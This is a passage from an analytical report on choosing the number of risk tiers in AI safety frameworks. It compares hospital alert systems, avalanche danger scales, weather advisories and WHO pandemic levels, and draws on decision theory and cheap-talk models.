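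Even this small rise may not mean that doctors were paying more attention. They accepted 398 of these warnings before the change and 175 after it. Suppose the number of severe warnings stayed the same and doctors had always accepted 3.9% of them, the rate after the change. Then 175 of the 398 accepted earlier would have been severe, and the other 223 would have come from 14,756 intermediate warnings, a rate of 1.5%. Together, the two groups give the 2.1% acceptance rate the hospital saw before the change. So the average could have risen just because the hospital removed the warnings that doctors accepted least. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no improvement if they had been able to track severe warnings alone.

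Doctors did not accept other kinds of warning more often after the intermediate warnings disappeared, though they should have if the intermediate warnings had been wearing them out. They accepted 7.7% of warnings about duplicate drugs both before and after, while acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, part of the group that Paterno studied, later made a change that was roughly the reverse of her comparison. Until 2015, the prescribing system in its outpatient clinics blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required doctors to give a reason before overriding a moderate warning, and showed the mildest warnings as information. The hospital then bought a commercial system whose three levels differed only in color, icon and label, and all of them interrupted the doctor. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe warnings,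 and from 29.3% to 7.5% for moderate ones.

The new system also used a much longer list of interactions and interrupted doctors about six times as often, so the number of warnings alone could have caused the drop in acceptance. The hospital tested this in March 2016 by hiding the mildest warnings, which halved the number of interruptions from drug interactions. Acceptance of the most severe warnings rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of moderate ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. The hospital tracked each level separately, so these figures avoid the problem with the Bayview figures. Showing fewer warnings helped, but it reversed only a small part of the drop.

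### Why adding levels and removing one both worked

The hospital in Paterno's study did better with more levels and Boston Medical Center did better with fewer, but both gave each level its own response and stopped interrupting people when no response was needed. Paterno's hospital blocked some orders, questioned others and let the rest through. On the Boston ward, staff acted on a sound and could read a message when they had time. Doctors and nurses at both hospitals could still see the information from the mildest warnings on a screen.

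Bayview removed warnings but did not change the response to those it kept, and the new system at Brigham and Women's used the same response for all three of its levels. Acceptance was low at both hospitals, regardless of the number of levels. The pattern is reasonably consistent across four hospitals, but none ran a randomized trial and several changed more than one thing at once.

Acceptance rates are also a limited measure, because doctors are sometimes right to override a warning. Paterno reviewed the medical literature and found that it did not always support the warnings in her system. None of these prescribing studies measured whether fewer patients came to harm.

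Newer research hasn't settled the matter. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies of alarms in intensive care and sorts the remedies into five groups, such as training nurses and tailoring limits to each patient. None of the groups is about the number of priority levels. The review warns that the studies rarely measured patient outcomes, and cites an earlier analysis that found only a small overall effect on how often alarms sounded. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that it is uncertain which measures work best or whether the benefits last.

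### How far this applies to rare decisions

An intensive care nurse may have to deal with 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. AI developers make far fewer decisions about tiers. A company that released ten models a year and rated each one in four risk domains would make 40 ratings a year, about as many as the audible alarms from one bed in San Francisco in five hours.

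Adding tiers would not increase the number of ratings, and it would add only a few threshold crossings. A patient's heart rate can cross the same limit hundreds of times a day, whereas a company's most capable model usually crosses a threshold once and its successors stay above it. If a company tracks four domains, moving from one threshold in each to three, which creates four tiers, raises the number of first crossings it has to announce from four to 12, probably spread over several years. Eight more announcements will not overwhelm anybody, so overload is a poor argument against four tiers.

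Overload is a more realistic worry in the safeguards themselves. Developers use automated systems to flag suspicious conversations with customers and risky actions by AI agents. If people have to review many of these flags and most are harmless, their position is much like a nurse's, and the hospital research applies fairly directly.

But people can ignore warnings even when they are infrequent. In the clinics that Paterno studied, 1,510 clinicians received the 3,843 interrupting warnings, an average of about two and a half each in a year, yet they overrode more than half of the level 2 warnings. They probably judged many of the warnings not worth acting on, since a few interruptions a year are unlikely to have worn most of them out. Some clinicians will have had far more than the average, though, and they may have been tired of other pop-ups. Similarly, most of the public did nothing about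 orange terrorism alerts, although there were only five nationwide.

This is the part of the hospital evidence that applies to AI frameworks. People learn what a label means from what happens when they see it, and if nothing happens, they have little reason to look closely the next time. Microsoft's medium tier has this weakness. The hospital evidence suggests two fixes, either of which would be better than a tier that calls for attention but requires no action. One is to attach a duty to the tier, as Google did with its tracked levels. The duty can be as light as the written reason that level 2 required. The other is to drop the tier but keep publishing the test scores, much as the Boston ward kept its silent messages.

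A block like the one on level 1 drug orders is harder for an AI company to copy. It worked because a committee had decided in advance which combinations to forbid, and the doctor placing the order couldn't change the list. The committee also used blocks sparingly, and only 21 pairs of drugs triggered one in the clinics in a year. An AI company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them. A block would have the same effect there only if someone other than the people running a launch had the power to stop it.

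Bayview's researchers advise showing a warning when a doctor first chooses a drug, not when the doctor is about to sign a batch of orders. By then the doctor has done most of the work and may be reluctant to start again. No study here isolates the effect of timing, but the reasoning applies more strongly to a company that has spent months training a model and announced a launch date. This is a reason to set thresholds that take effect during development, including low ones that only require the company to start preparing safeguards.

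An alarm that is always on also needs a rule for changing its settings. On the Boston ward, a nurse could change an alarm's settings only if a second nurse agreed, and a doctor's order had to follow. Google could similarly require a second person to approve any change to an alert threshold, which would add little work when the decision comes up only a few times a year.

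## Avalanche, weather and pandemic scales that changed their number of levels

Skiers in Switzerland complained that one avalanche danger level covered too wide a range of danger, and Swiss forecasters responded by dividing it. Overload is not the main problem for avalanche scales, because a forecaster rates a region only once or twice a day, while a hospital patient's monitor can sound hundreds of alarms. The pace of a frontier safety framework is much closer to the forecaster's.

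### Five avalanche levels, two of them in constant use

Europe's avalanche services adopted a common five-level danger scale in 1993. The level depends on how easily the snow gives way, how many places have snow that unstable, and how large the avalanches could be. *Danger levels*, a guide from SLF, the institute that issues the Swiss avalanche forecast, gives rough figures for how often forecasters use each level and how many people die at it.

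| Level | Share of winter days | Share of avalanche deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | About 20% | About 5% |
| 2 (moderate) | 40–50% | About 30% |
| 3 (considerable) | About 30% | About 50% |
| 4 (high) | About 2% | About 10% |
| 5 (very high) | Very few | About 1% |

Most avalanche forecasts are level 2 or 3, and about four in five avalanche deaths happen on those days. Level 4 is more dangerous per day, with a tenth of the deaths on about a fiftieth of the days, but fewer people die at that level overall because it is rare and many people stay off the slopes.

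In a 2014 survey, Swiss users asked the institute to split level 3 in two. *Introducing Sublevels in the Swiss Avalanche Forecast* (Lucas, Grüter and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why the forecasters didn't. A sixth level would have broken with the European scale. It would also have needed written definitions for two kinds of "considerable" danger, and the forecasters had little objective data to base them on. People's judgements also become less reliable when they have to choose among many categories.

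The forecasters decided to make two judgements instead. They first choose one of the five levels from its written definition. Then they compare the conditions with others at the same level and mark the danger as low (−), middle (=) or high (+) within it. A 3+ means the danger is high for level 3. The forecasters didn't need a written definition of "3+" because they relied on their experience of how much days at level 3 vary.

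They began doing this in the winter of 2016–17 but kept the sub-levels out of the public bulletin. They soon found that they could not subdivide level 1. They also gave most wet-snow ratings at levels 2 and 3 a plus, so they stopped using sub-levels for wet snow. That left 13 possible grades for dry snow: level 1 and three sub-levels in each of the other four levels.

*Subdivision of danger levels in the avalanche bulletin* (Heggli, 2022) announced that the institute would start publishing the sub-levels that winter. The main map still shows only the five levels, and users see the sub-level when they select a region.

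### Whether the finer grades matched the danger

No instrument measures avalanche danger directly. In *On the correlation between a sub-level qualifier refining the danger level*, Techel, Mayer and colleagues (2022) therefore compared five winters of unpublished sub-levels with measures that should rise with danger: natural avalanches, human-triggered avalanches, cracks and collapses in the snow, stability tests, accidents, and the output of two computer models. A measure that rose from one level to the next should also have risen from one sub-level to the next. It did in 69 of 74 comparisons and fell in only two.

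Counts of natural avalanches show how much the danger can vary within a level. The counts are typical numbers per 1,000 square kilometers of terrain where avalanches can start.

| Forecast | Medium avalanches | Large avalanches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 2− | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2= | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2+ | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 3− | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 3= | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 3+ | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| 4− | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| 4= | 16.1 | 8.2 |
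| 4+ | 84 | 41.2 |
| 5− | 31.9 | 24.2 |

The number of medium avalanches rose by less than half from 2+ to 3−, but more than tripled from 3− to 3+. The number of large avalanches rose about sevenfold from 3− to 3+. Avalanche activity therefore escalated much more within level 3 than on entering it.

Accidents followed a similar pattern. To allow for how many people were out, Techel and colleagues compared 379 accidents with GPS tracks from about 2,500 ski tours. The accident rate was 2.8 times as high at 3+ as at 3−, and 2.5 times as high at 2+ as at 2−, so a skier who knew only the full level was missing a large difference in risk. For comparison, SLF's *Survey on danger level subdivisions* (2023) estimates that risk rises about fourfold from one full level to the next.

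The computer models are a useful check because forecasters had not used them when choosing the sub-levels. One model predicted the danger level and the other predicted how much of the snow was unstable. Both predictions rose steadily with the sub-levels, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.76 (1 is a perfect match). These correlations cover the whole scale, so they partly reflect differences between the five main levels. Correlations with stability tests were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.2.

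These results are averages, and a single rating is less certain. Swiss forecasters draft their assessments separately before they meet. In more than 45,000 comparisons between two drafts, they chose the same sub-level 59% of the time and were one sub-level apart in another 33%. There is also little evidence at the top of the scale, where the figures for natural avalanches at 4+ and 5− come from only seven and five cases, respectively. This may be why some numbers in the table fall as the forecast danger rises.

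Sub-levels can also make a wrong rating less misleading. In an earlier study cited by Techel and colleagues, the danger level that pairs of trained observers agreed on after a day in the field differed from the forecast 19% of the time. In 70% of those cases, the forecasters had chosen the sub-level closest to the observers' level, for example 3− when the observers reported a 2. A developer could also say that a model is near the top or bottom of a tier. This would have been useful for OpenAI's Astra, which was close to the line between High and Critical.

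### How skiers read the levels

In March 2023, a few months after the sub-levels appeared, 3,403 people answered a survey about them. Lucas and colleagues found that 94% understood that 2+ is more dangerous than 2− and that 3− means the lower end of level 3. Only 57% also understood that a plain "2" could be anywhere in level 2, while "2=" is near the middle. SLF thinks confusing the two probably makes no practical difference.

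About 85% found the sub-levels at least partly useful. Many of the critics worried that people would treat a 3− as a 2, or that the symbols suggested more precision than a forecast can have. Mountain guides and ski patrollers were more likely than people with little training to call the sub-levels confusing or dangerous (14% versus 8%). They also had less to gain because they could probably already work out the same information from the written forecast.

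The answers about behavior were mostly reassuring. Some 46% said they would now avoid certain tours at 3+ that they would once have done at level 3, while only 27% said they would now do tours at 3− that they had avoided at level 3. Only 3% had become bolder at 3− without becoming more careful at 3+, which was the group that most concerned SLF.

The survey is decent evidence that people understood the sub-levels, but weaker evidence that the sub-levels made them safer. The respondents were volunteers, 83% were men, and they described their own behavior after a winter with little snow. The survey can't show whether fewer people had accidents.

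Avalanche services in Austria and Germany worried that skiers would read a 3+ as less dangerous than a 3, because 1 is the best school grade there and a 3+ is better than a 3. Among people who mostly ski in those countries, 88% got both basic questions right, compared with 94% of those who mostly ski in Switzerland or Liechtenstein. The school grades may explain the gap, but skiers in Austria and Germany may also have seen the sub-levels less often.

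People can also misread the five main levels. *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) studied how people in North America understand a similar scale. According to a referee's report, *Review of “A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale”*, respondents thought danger rose by equal steps, while research finds that it rises exponentially. If risk quadruples at each level, level 3 is 16 times as dangerous as level 1, but a reader who goes by the numbers might guess three times. The referee adds that the levels still had strongly different effects on how people planned their trips. People may therefore respond sensibly to a scale without understanding how far apart its levels are.

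The right amount of detail also depends on who uses the scale. Sub-levels within level 4 make little difference to most skiers, because conditions off the marked runs are too dangerous for them throughout that level. Local services that protect roads and villages care a great deal about where in level 4 the danger lies, but little about whether the level is 1, 2 or 3. A regulator and a developer's security team might similarly need fine distinctions at different points on a capability scale.

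Europe's avalanche services are making the wording of their shared scale clearer but will keep its five levels, according to SLF's *Whether you're a beginner or an avalanche expert, your opinion counts*. SLF's *Thank you 18000 times!* describes a survey on the new wording, which more than 18,000 people answered. Between 10% and 20% of them misread "generally safe avalanche situation", which forecasters use for days when an avalanche is very unlikely but still possible. EAWS, the association of European avalanche services, planned a vote on the revised scale for October 2026 and aims to introduce it in the winter of 2027–28.

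### Retiring the weather "advisory"

The US National Weather Service decided to remove a level because people misunderstood it. *NWS Hazard Simplification Project*, a set of slides, defines the three main terms the agency uses for dangerous weather. The terms depend separately on how serious the event is and on how soon or how surely it will happen.

| | Possible but not certain | Happening or about to happen |
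|---|---|---|
| Threatens life or property | Watch | Warning |
| Less serious | No main term | Advisory |

A watch and an advisory both rank below a warning, a watch because the danger may not come and an advisory because the conditions, which have arrived or soon will, are milder. People should prepare during a watch and take care during an advisory, but the names do little to make this difference clear.

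The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification*, a handout making the case for change, describes "advisory" as the least understood of the alert terms and reports that people often confuse it with "watch". A driver who mistakes a winter advisory for a watch may think ice could form tomorrow when it is already on the road.

The handout proposed keeping only watches and warnings, so that the agency "raises the flag" only for major events. In 2021, the National Weather Service's *NWS Advances Major Changes to Hazard Messaging Headlines* announced that plain-language headlines would replace advisories and special weather statements, which cover even less serious or shorter events. Each headline would begin with the hazard in capital letters, such as SNOW or WIND, followed by a short description of the hazard or its effects. The criteria for watches and warnings would stay the same.

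The National Weather Service's plan removes the "advisory" label but keeps most of the information. According to a "frequently asked questions" sheet from the agency, maps and local forecasts will still show hazards that now get an advisory. The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Project* (2023) adds that the new messages will list what is expected, where, when and with what effects, and will include a computer-readable code. The ward at Boston Medical Center similarly turned minor alarms into silent messages.

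The agency's research is a good reason to stop using the word "advisory", but a weaker reason to have no named category, since a clearer name might also have fixed the confusion. The fairest test would be to show people the same forecast with the old label, a new label and a plain headline, and compare what they decide to do.

Dropping the "advisory" label would also create problems for people who understand it. A school district or road department that acts whenever an advisory appears would need a new rule, which would be harder to base on "SNOW" followed by a sentence than on a single word. The lower tier includes some serious events, since snow that falls short of a warning can still cause a fatal crash.

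The agency's exceptions suggest some users need a lower tier. The National Weather Service's *A Haz Simp Revamp decision has been made!* says advisories for tropical cyclones and space weather will keep their names. Small craft advisories, for boats, will become warnings, which keeps the alert prominent but makes "warning" cover milder conditions at sea. The agency was still considering what to do about tsunami advisories, which tell people to leave the water and the beach, while a tsunami warning can mean evacuating inland. Merging the two levels would either send people inland unnecessarily or leave swimmers without a clear alert.

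In 2021, the agency planned to make the change no earlier than 2024, but it later moved the date to no earlier than 2025 and then 2026, to leave time for public outreach and for its partners and software to adjust. WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024) reported that the agency simplified its cold-weather alerts under the same project in October 2024. Wind chill warnings became extreme cold warnings, and wind chill advisories became cold weather advisories, a new kind of advisory introduced three years after the agency decided to retire most of them.

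The National Weather Service still used "advisory" as an official term in September 2026, when its *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026) asked for comments on a new data format for watches, warnings and advisories. The agency was also considering dropping the computer-readable code it had planned to attach to the plain headlines.

The agency has also considered adding a level at the top. Slides from the National Weather Service (2026) describe a request for comments on a "Particularly Dangerous Situation" version of its red flag warning, which covers weather that could spread wildfires. Forecasters would rarely if ever use it in New York or New England, according to the slides. The two plans are compatible, since the agency wants to remove a lower label that people confuse with another one and may need a way to mark the few warnings that are much worse than the rest.

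### The six pandemic phases

The World Health Organization (WHO) went through a similar argument about influenza, but mainly about what the levels measured. Its April 2009 guidance divided the path to a pandemic into six phases. In phases 1 to 3, a flu virus circulated mainly in animals and caused at most a few human infections. Phase 4 meant sustained spread between people, and phase 5 meant such spread in two countries in the same WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant the virus was also spreading in a country in another region.

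None of the phases depended on how sick people became. When a new H1N1 "swine flu" virus appeared that spring, WHO went from phase 3 to phase 5 in three days at the end of April. The virus seemed mild in most patients, and several governments, including Britain's, asked WHO in May to consider severity before declaring phase 6. WHO waited until June 11, when it had counted nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, called the pandemic moderate in severity.

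Critics faulted WHO both for delaying phase 6 and for declaring it. The virus had arguably met the written definition in May, when it was spreading in Japanese communities, so the delay made the rule look negotiable. Many people took the highest phase to mean the greatest danger, so the declaration seemed alarmist once most cases turned out to be mild. It also committed some governments to spending money, because their contracts to buy vaccine took effect at phase 6.

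The critics included the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, which accused WHO in 2010 of exaggerating the threat. Suspicion grew because in May 2009 WHO had removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths" from a web page about pandemics. WHO replied that the phrase had never been part of its formal definition of a pandemic. Most patients had mild illness, as critics pointed out, but later research estimated that the virus killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, far more than the 18,500 or so deaths that laboratories confirmed.

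In 2011, an independent review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, a US public health expert, found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticized WHO for having no clear measure of severity. The committee also considered the phases needlessly complex because there were more phases than different responses. It recommended simplifying the phases and finding a way to measure severity.

WHO reduced its pandemic phases to four in 2013: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. They describe the course of a pandemic, including its end, rather than increasing degrees of danger. WHO also told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments and not to follow the global phase automatically.

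Separating phases from actions was probably more important than reducing the number of phases from six to four. A country with no cases and one with full hospitals need different responses, even during the same global phase. WHO later developed a separate severity assessment, which rates how easily flu spreads, how ill it makes people, and its effect on health services and society. If WHO had used only the four phases in 2009, it could still have announced a pandemic without telling people how severe it was.

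### A yes-or-no emergency

WHO can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern" for any disease under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement between countries whose modern version took effect in June 2007. The director-general, advised by an expert committee, decides whether an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries by spreading, and may need a coordinated response. Until 2025, the answer could only be yes or no.

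WHO's emergency committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, to discuss the COVID-19 outbreak and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert because the available options were too restrictive. The committee met again a week later, and WHO declared an emergency on January 30, when there were 98 known cases and no deaths outside China.

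An intermediate level could therefore have warned governments about a week earlier. That might have helped in a fast-moving outbreak, but governments lost more time after WHO declared an emergency. An independent panel that reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month because too many countries waited to see what would happen. When WHO started calling the outbreak a pandemic on March 11, it had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the regulations, but it got much more attention than the emergency declaration.

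The same emergency label had covered both situations. WHO had also used it for very different threats, including Zika in 2016 and polio since 2014. The polio emergency lasted more than ten years, longer than US aviation stayed at orange. A government that heard about another emergency in January 2020 could not tell from the label whether it was facing a regional outbreak or a threat to its whole economy. It could have learned more from WHO's briefings, though, so the label does not fully explain the delay.

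Several groups proposed adding a level below an emergency after 2020. In 2021, a review committee suggested that WHO issue a "World Alert and Response Notice" for events that needed urgent action but didn't qualify as an emergency. The United States proposed an "intermediate public health alert" in 2022, and countries later negotiated over an "early action alert" but left it out of the final agreement. A lower alert can reach countries sooner, but WHO might have issued it often. Some governments might also have responded with travel or trade restrictions that discouraged others from reporting outbreaks.

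Countries added a higher level instead. They adopted the amended regulations by consensus on June 1, 2024, according to Switzerland's Federal Office of Public Health. The amendments took effect in most countries on September 19, 2025. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reported that WHO could now declare a "pandemic emergency" as its highest alert.

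A pandemic emergency must first qualify as an ordinary international emergency. The disease must also have spread widely within several countries, exceeded what their health systems can handle, and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require a faster and broader international response. The new level avoids the main fault of phase 6 because a virus cannot qualify through spread alone. WHO can also act before hospitals are full, because a high risk is enough. But experts can disagree about whether a risk is high, so the committee could split over the new level as it did over the old one.

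According to the South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, the amendments that added the new level give WHO no new powers but help countries cooperate on fair access to vaccines, treatments and tests. The Swiss government accepted the amendments with a reservation and stressed that Switzerland would still decide its own measures in a pandemic. The United States rejected them in July 2025, although it had started the amendment process, as Burci (2026) notes in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*.

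### Levels that were too wide and levels that confused people

The best evidence that a wide level hid rising danger comes from level 3 of the avalanche scale, because forecasters could compare their ratings on hundreds of days with what happened in the mountains. WHO's emergency label was also too wide in early 2020, but nobody knows how many governments would have acted in February if a higher label had existed. The Weather Service's proposed top grade of fire warning suggests a similar problem, though a proposal isn't evidence that the existing warnings failed.

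"Advisory" is the clearest case of an extra level confusing people. The Swiss sub-levels added more grades but confused far fewer people, probably because each one is part of a level that skiers already knew. A skier who doesn't understand the plus in 3+ can ignore it and still know that the danger is 3, whereas knowing "watch" and "warning" doesn't help someone understand "advisory" in the same way. Google's tracked level for CBRN weapons is closer to an advisory because readers have to learn how "tracked" differs from "critical", although the duties attached to it give Google's staff a reason to learn.

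WHO's six phases caused confusion mainly because people expected the highest phase to mean the most severe disease. Having fewer phases would not have prevented the 2009 dispute if WHO had still defined the top phase by spread alone. There was good reason to merge the early phases, because they added complexity without calling for clearly different responses, but few people outside public health had paid attention to them.

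## What the cases share and how to work out a number

Changing the number of levels has had mixed results, both in AI frameworks and elsewhere. The counts in this table include the ordinary state below the lowest threshold or alert, except those for hospitals and US weather alerts, which include only the types of alert.

| Case | Levels before and after | Audience | How often someone sets a rating | Own action for each level? | Result |
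|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 4, then 3 | Staff and public | Each major model | No, then yes | Clearer duties, but a wide gap below Critical |
| Google, CBRN, 2026 | 2, then 3 | Staff and public | Each frontier model | Yes | New duties below the critical level, with a vague boundary |
| Anthropic, AI research, 2026 | 3, then 2 | Staff and public | Each major model | Yes | One hard-to-test threshold gone, and more progress below the next |
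| US terrorism alerts, 2011 | 5, then 3 | Public, police and businesses | A few times a year at most | No, then advice in each alert | Apparently no alert ever issued |
| US terrorism bulletins, 2015 | 3, then 4 | Public, police and businesses | Irregularly | Advice in each notice | Filled a gap, but officials did not always use them |
| Drug warnings at two hospitals | 1 at one, 3 at the other | Doctors | Tens of thousands of times a year | No at the first, yes at the second | Doctors accepted 10% at the first and 29% at the second |
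| Drug warnings, Johns Hopkins Bayview, 2014 | 2, then 1 | Doctors | Thousands of times a year | No | Acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9% |
| Drug warnings, Brigham and Women's, 2015 | 3, then 3 | Doctors | Many times a day | Yes, then no | Acceptance of the most severe fell from 100% to 8.4% |
| Heart ward, Boston Medical Center | Middle level removed | Nurses | Several times a minute | No, then yes | 89% fewer audible alarms |
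| Swiss avalanche forecast, 2022 | 5, then 13 grades within the same 5 | Skiers and local services | Once or twice a day | No | Grades matched the danger, and most users understood them |
| US weather advisories | 3, then 2 (planned) | Public and local agencies | Daily | Partly | Repeatedly delayed |
| WHO flu phases, 2013 | 6, then 4 | Governments | Rarely | No | Simpler, with severity rated separately |
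| WHO emergencies, 2025 | 2, then 3 | Governments | Rarely | No | Too new to judge |

### Labels that give orders and labels that inform

The hospital cases suggest that when labels are meant to prompt staff to act, the number of labels matters less than whether each one requires a different response.

The Swiss avalanche grades don't fit this pattern. They aren't tied to set actions, yet most users found them useful, because skiers decide for themselves how much danger to accept. One skier might cancel a steep tour at 3− and another only at 3+. A scale that informs many separate decisions can be finer than one that determines what staff do.

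These comparisons have limits. Most of the organizations changed several things at once. Hospitals and avalanche services can also check their ratings against what happened, whereas an AI developer hopes never to see the catastrophe its top tier describes. The largest difference is probably that a developer grades its own product and loses money if the grade is high, while a Swiss avalanche forecaster has no comparable stake in calling a slope safe.

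### Why merging tiers needs a justification

Because of a theorem David Blackwell proved in 1951, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants fewer tiers. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a modern proof. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other signal alone, by adding noise or discarding detail. Merging two tiers is a garbling, since anyone who knows the original tier can work out the merged one. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states that expected utility "cannot increase under garbling", whatever the decision.

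Someone who sees four tiers can always treat two of them as one, and so can follow any rule that uses three tiers.

Suppose half of a developer's models are in a low tier and half are in a medium tier. Extra safeguards cost 2 units per model and prevent all harm. Without them, the expected harm is 1 unit for a low-tier model and 5 for a medium-tier one. A developer that can tell the tiers apart protects only the medium-tier models, so its average loss is 1.5 units per model (1 unit of harm for each low-tier model and 2 units of safeguards for each medium-tier one). If it merges the tiers, its best choice is to protect every model, which raises the average loss to 2 units. But if the expected harm from a medium-tier model were only 1.5 units, the developer would leave both kinds unprotected whether or not it merged the tiers, so merging would not increase its loss.

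Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank every pair of scales. For example, it can't be used to judge whether OpenAI's old or new scale was better, because OpenAI redefined High and Critical when it dropped its lower levels, and nobody could derive a model's new level from its old one. The theorem also assumes a single rational decision-maker who can use the detail without extra time or effort. A case for fewer tiers therefore has to rest on something that breaks these assumptions, mainly noise in the tests, limited attention, or the incentives of whoever reports the rating.

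### Noise

Test error does not by itself justify merging tiers. A noisy rating on four tiers still gives a careful reader at least as much information as the same rating on two. Error becomes a problem when people treat the label as certain, for example because a rule attaches expensive duties to it. A wrong label then leads to the wrong safeguards, and staff argue over models near a boundary between tiers.

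Risk matrices are commonly used tables that turn uncertain judgements into firm labels by assigning a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox called range compression, and different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

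A matrix can even rank risks backwards. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits each at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both scores are below 0.5 and medium if exactly one is above. Consider hazards whose two scores add up to 0.75, so that more likely ones are less severe. A hazard with scores of 0.4 and 0.35 is rated low, and its expected harm (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. One with scores of 0.7 and 0.05 is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.035. In this group, every medium hazard has a smaller expected harm than every low one. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for such cases.

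Most capability tiers avoid this reversal because they use a single scale. The expected-harm tiers that Caputo and colleagues proposed could produce it if a developer estimated likelihood and severity in broad bands and then combined the bands. Range compression affects any scale with wide tiers, including capability scales, and is a reason to use more tiers. Cox's point about inconsistent ratings supports fewer tiers, or at least better definitions. His paper is therefore a stronger argument against vague categories than for any particular number of tiers.

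### Attention

A scale with many tiers takes effort to build and read, and each extra tier adds less information than the one before. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) compares the choice of categories to quantization, which in engineering means rounding a continuous signal to a few values. Suppose models are spread evenly over a 100-point scale divided into equal tiers, and a reader who knows only a model's tier guesses the midpoint. The typical error (the root mean square) is the tier's width divided by the square root of 12. That is 29 points with one tier, 14 with two, 10 with three, 7 with four and 6 with five. The second tier removes about 14 points of error, and the fifth removes less than 2.

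The work involved doesn't shrink in the same way. A developer has to define each threshold, design tests for it and agree on a response. Regulators and journalists have to learn what each threshold means. For a developer that rates few models a year, this work matters more than alarm fatigue.

Coarse grades may also lead more companies to join a voluntary scheme. *Coarse Information Design* cites work by Harbaugh and Rasmusen on how coarse grading can increase the information available by giving more people a reason to pay for certification. A developer that fears an embarrassing score might agree to a broad rating. This argument is much weaker where the law already requires tests.

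*Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) offers another argument for merging, about labels that people work to earn, such as credentials. In its model, exact certification is "inefficiently fine", because merging a small group at the bottom saves more in effort than it loses in useful information. This probably doesn't support merging a framework's lowest tiers. People work to earn the attractive labels, and for an AI developer the attractive label is low danger. The bottom of Whitmeyer's scale would therefore correspond to the most dangerous models, which a regulator has the strongest reason to tell apart.

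### A company that reports on itself

The incentive argument comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In their model, an expert who knows the truth advises a decision-maker but wants a somewhat different decision, and can say anything without penalty. The expert's message then reveals only which of several intervals the truth is in, and the decision-maker does better as the expert's preferences become more similar to their own.

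In the case of AI, the expert is a developer and the decision-maker is a regulator. Suppose the regulator wants safeguards that match a model's danger, and the developer always wants safeguards suited to a model 5 points less dangerous on a 100-point scale. If the regulator believed exact scores, a developer with a 60-point model would report 55. The regulator would learn to discount its reports, and exact scores would stop being believable. Reports of a broad category can stay believable, because a developer that wants to understate the danger slightly would have to move down a whole category, which might bring weaker safeguards than it wants.

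Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the steps for the simplest version of the model, known as the uniform-quadratic case. The truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the decision and its own ideal. The bias, b, is the distance between the two ideals. At each boundary, the expert must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one before. If the shortest has length s, then N intervals have a total length of Ns + 2N(N − 1)b. The total must equal 1 and s must be above zero, so N categories can be credible only if

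2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the largest credible number is three. With a bias of 0.01, seven give 0.84 and eight give 1.12, so the limit is seven. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no message is credible.

For the developer with a 5-point bias, the three credible tiers run from 0 to 53, from 53 to 87 and from 87 to 100. The top tier is the narrowest because a report of great danger goes against the developer's interest and is therefore easier to believe. Reassuring reports serve the developer's interest, so they are credible only when they are vague. If this is roughly right, outsiders should put the most effort into checking models that developers rate as safe.

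Nobody has measured the bias b for an AI company, so the formula can't be used to calculate the number of tiers for a real framework. The bias can also vary. In Jain and Roy's model, a manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, when demand is fully revealed, the manager can credibly make five distinctions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. Similarly, an AI developer may be hardest to believe when a launch is most valuable.

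The limit also assumes that no one can verify what the developer says. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this assumption with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. An audited test result is closer to verifiable disclosure, though a company can still choose which tests to run. Even when claims are unverifiable, people can sometimes learn more than the formula's limit. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that random errors in the channel can improve communication at almost every level of bias. It cites a two-person example from the economist Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time allows communication that a reliable messenger would not.

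Outside testing can make a finer scale credible. A regulator that can't verify anything should expect only a few meaningful categories, but it should try to get access to the tests before settling for so few.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer measures one dangerous capability on a 100-point scale. The test results are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 6 points, so about two thirds of them are within 6 points of the true value.

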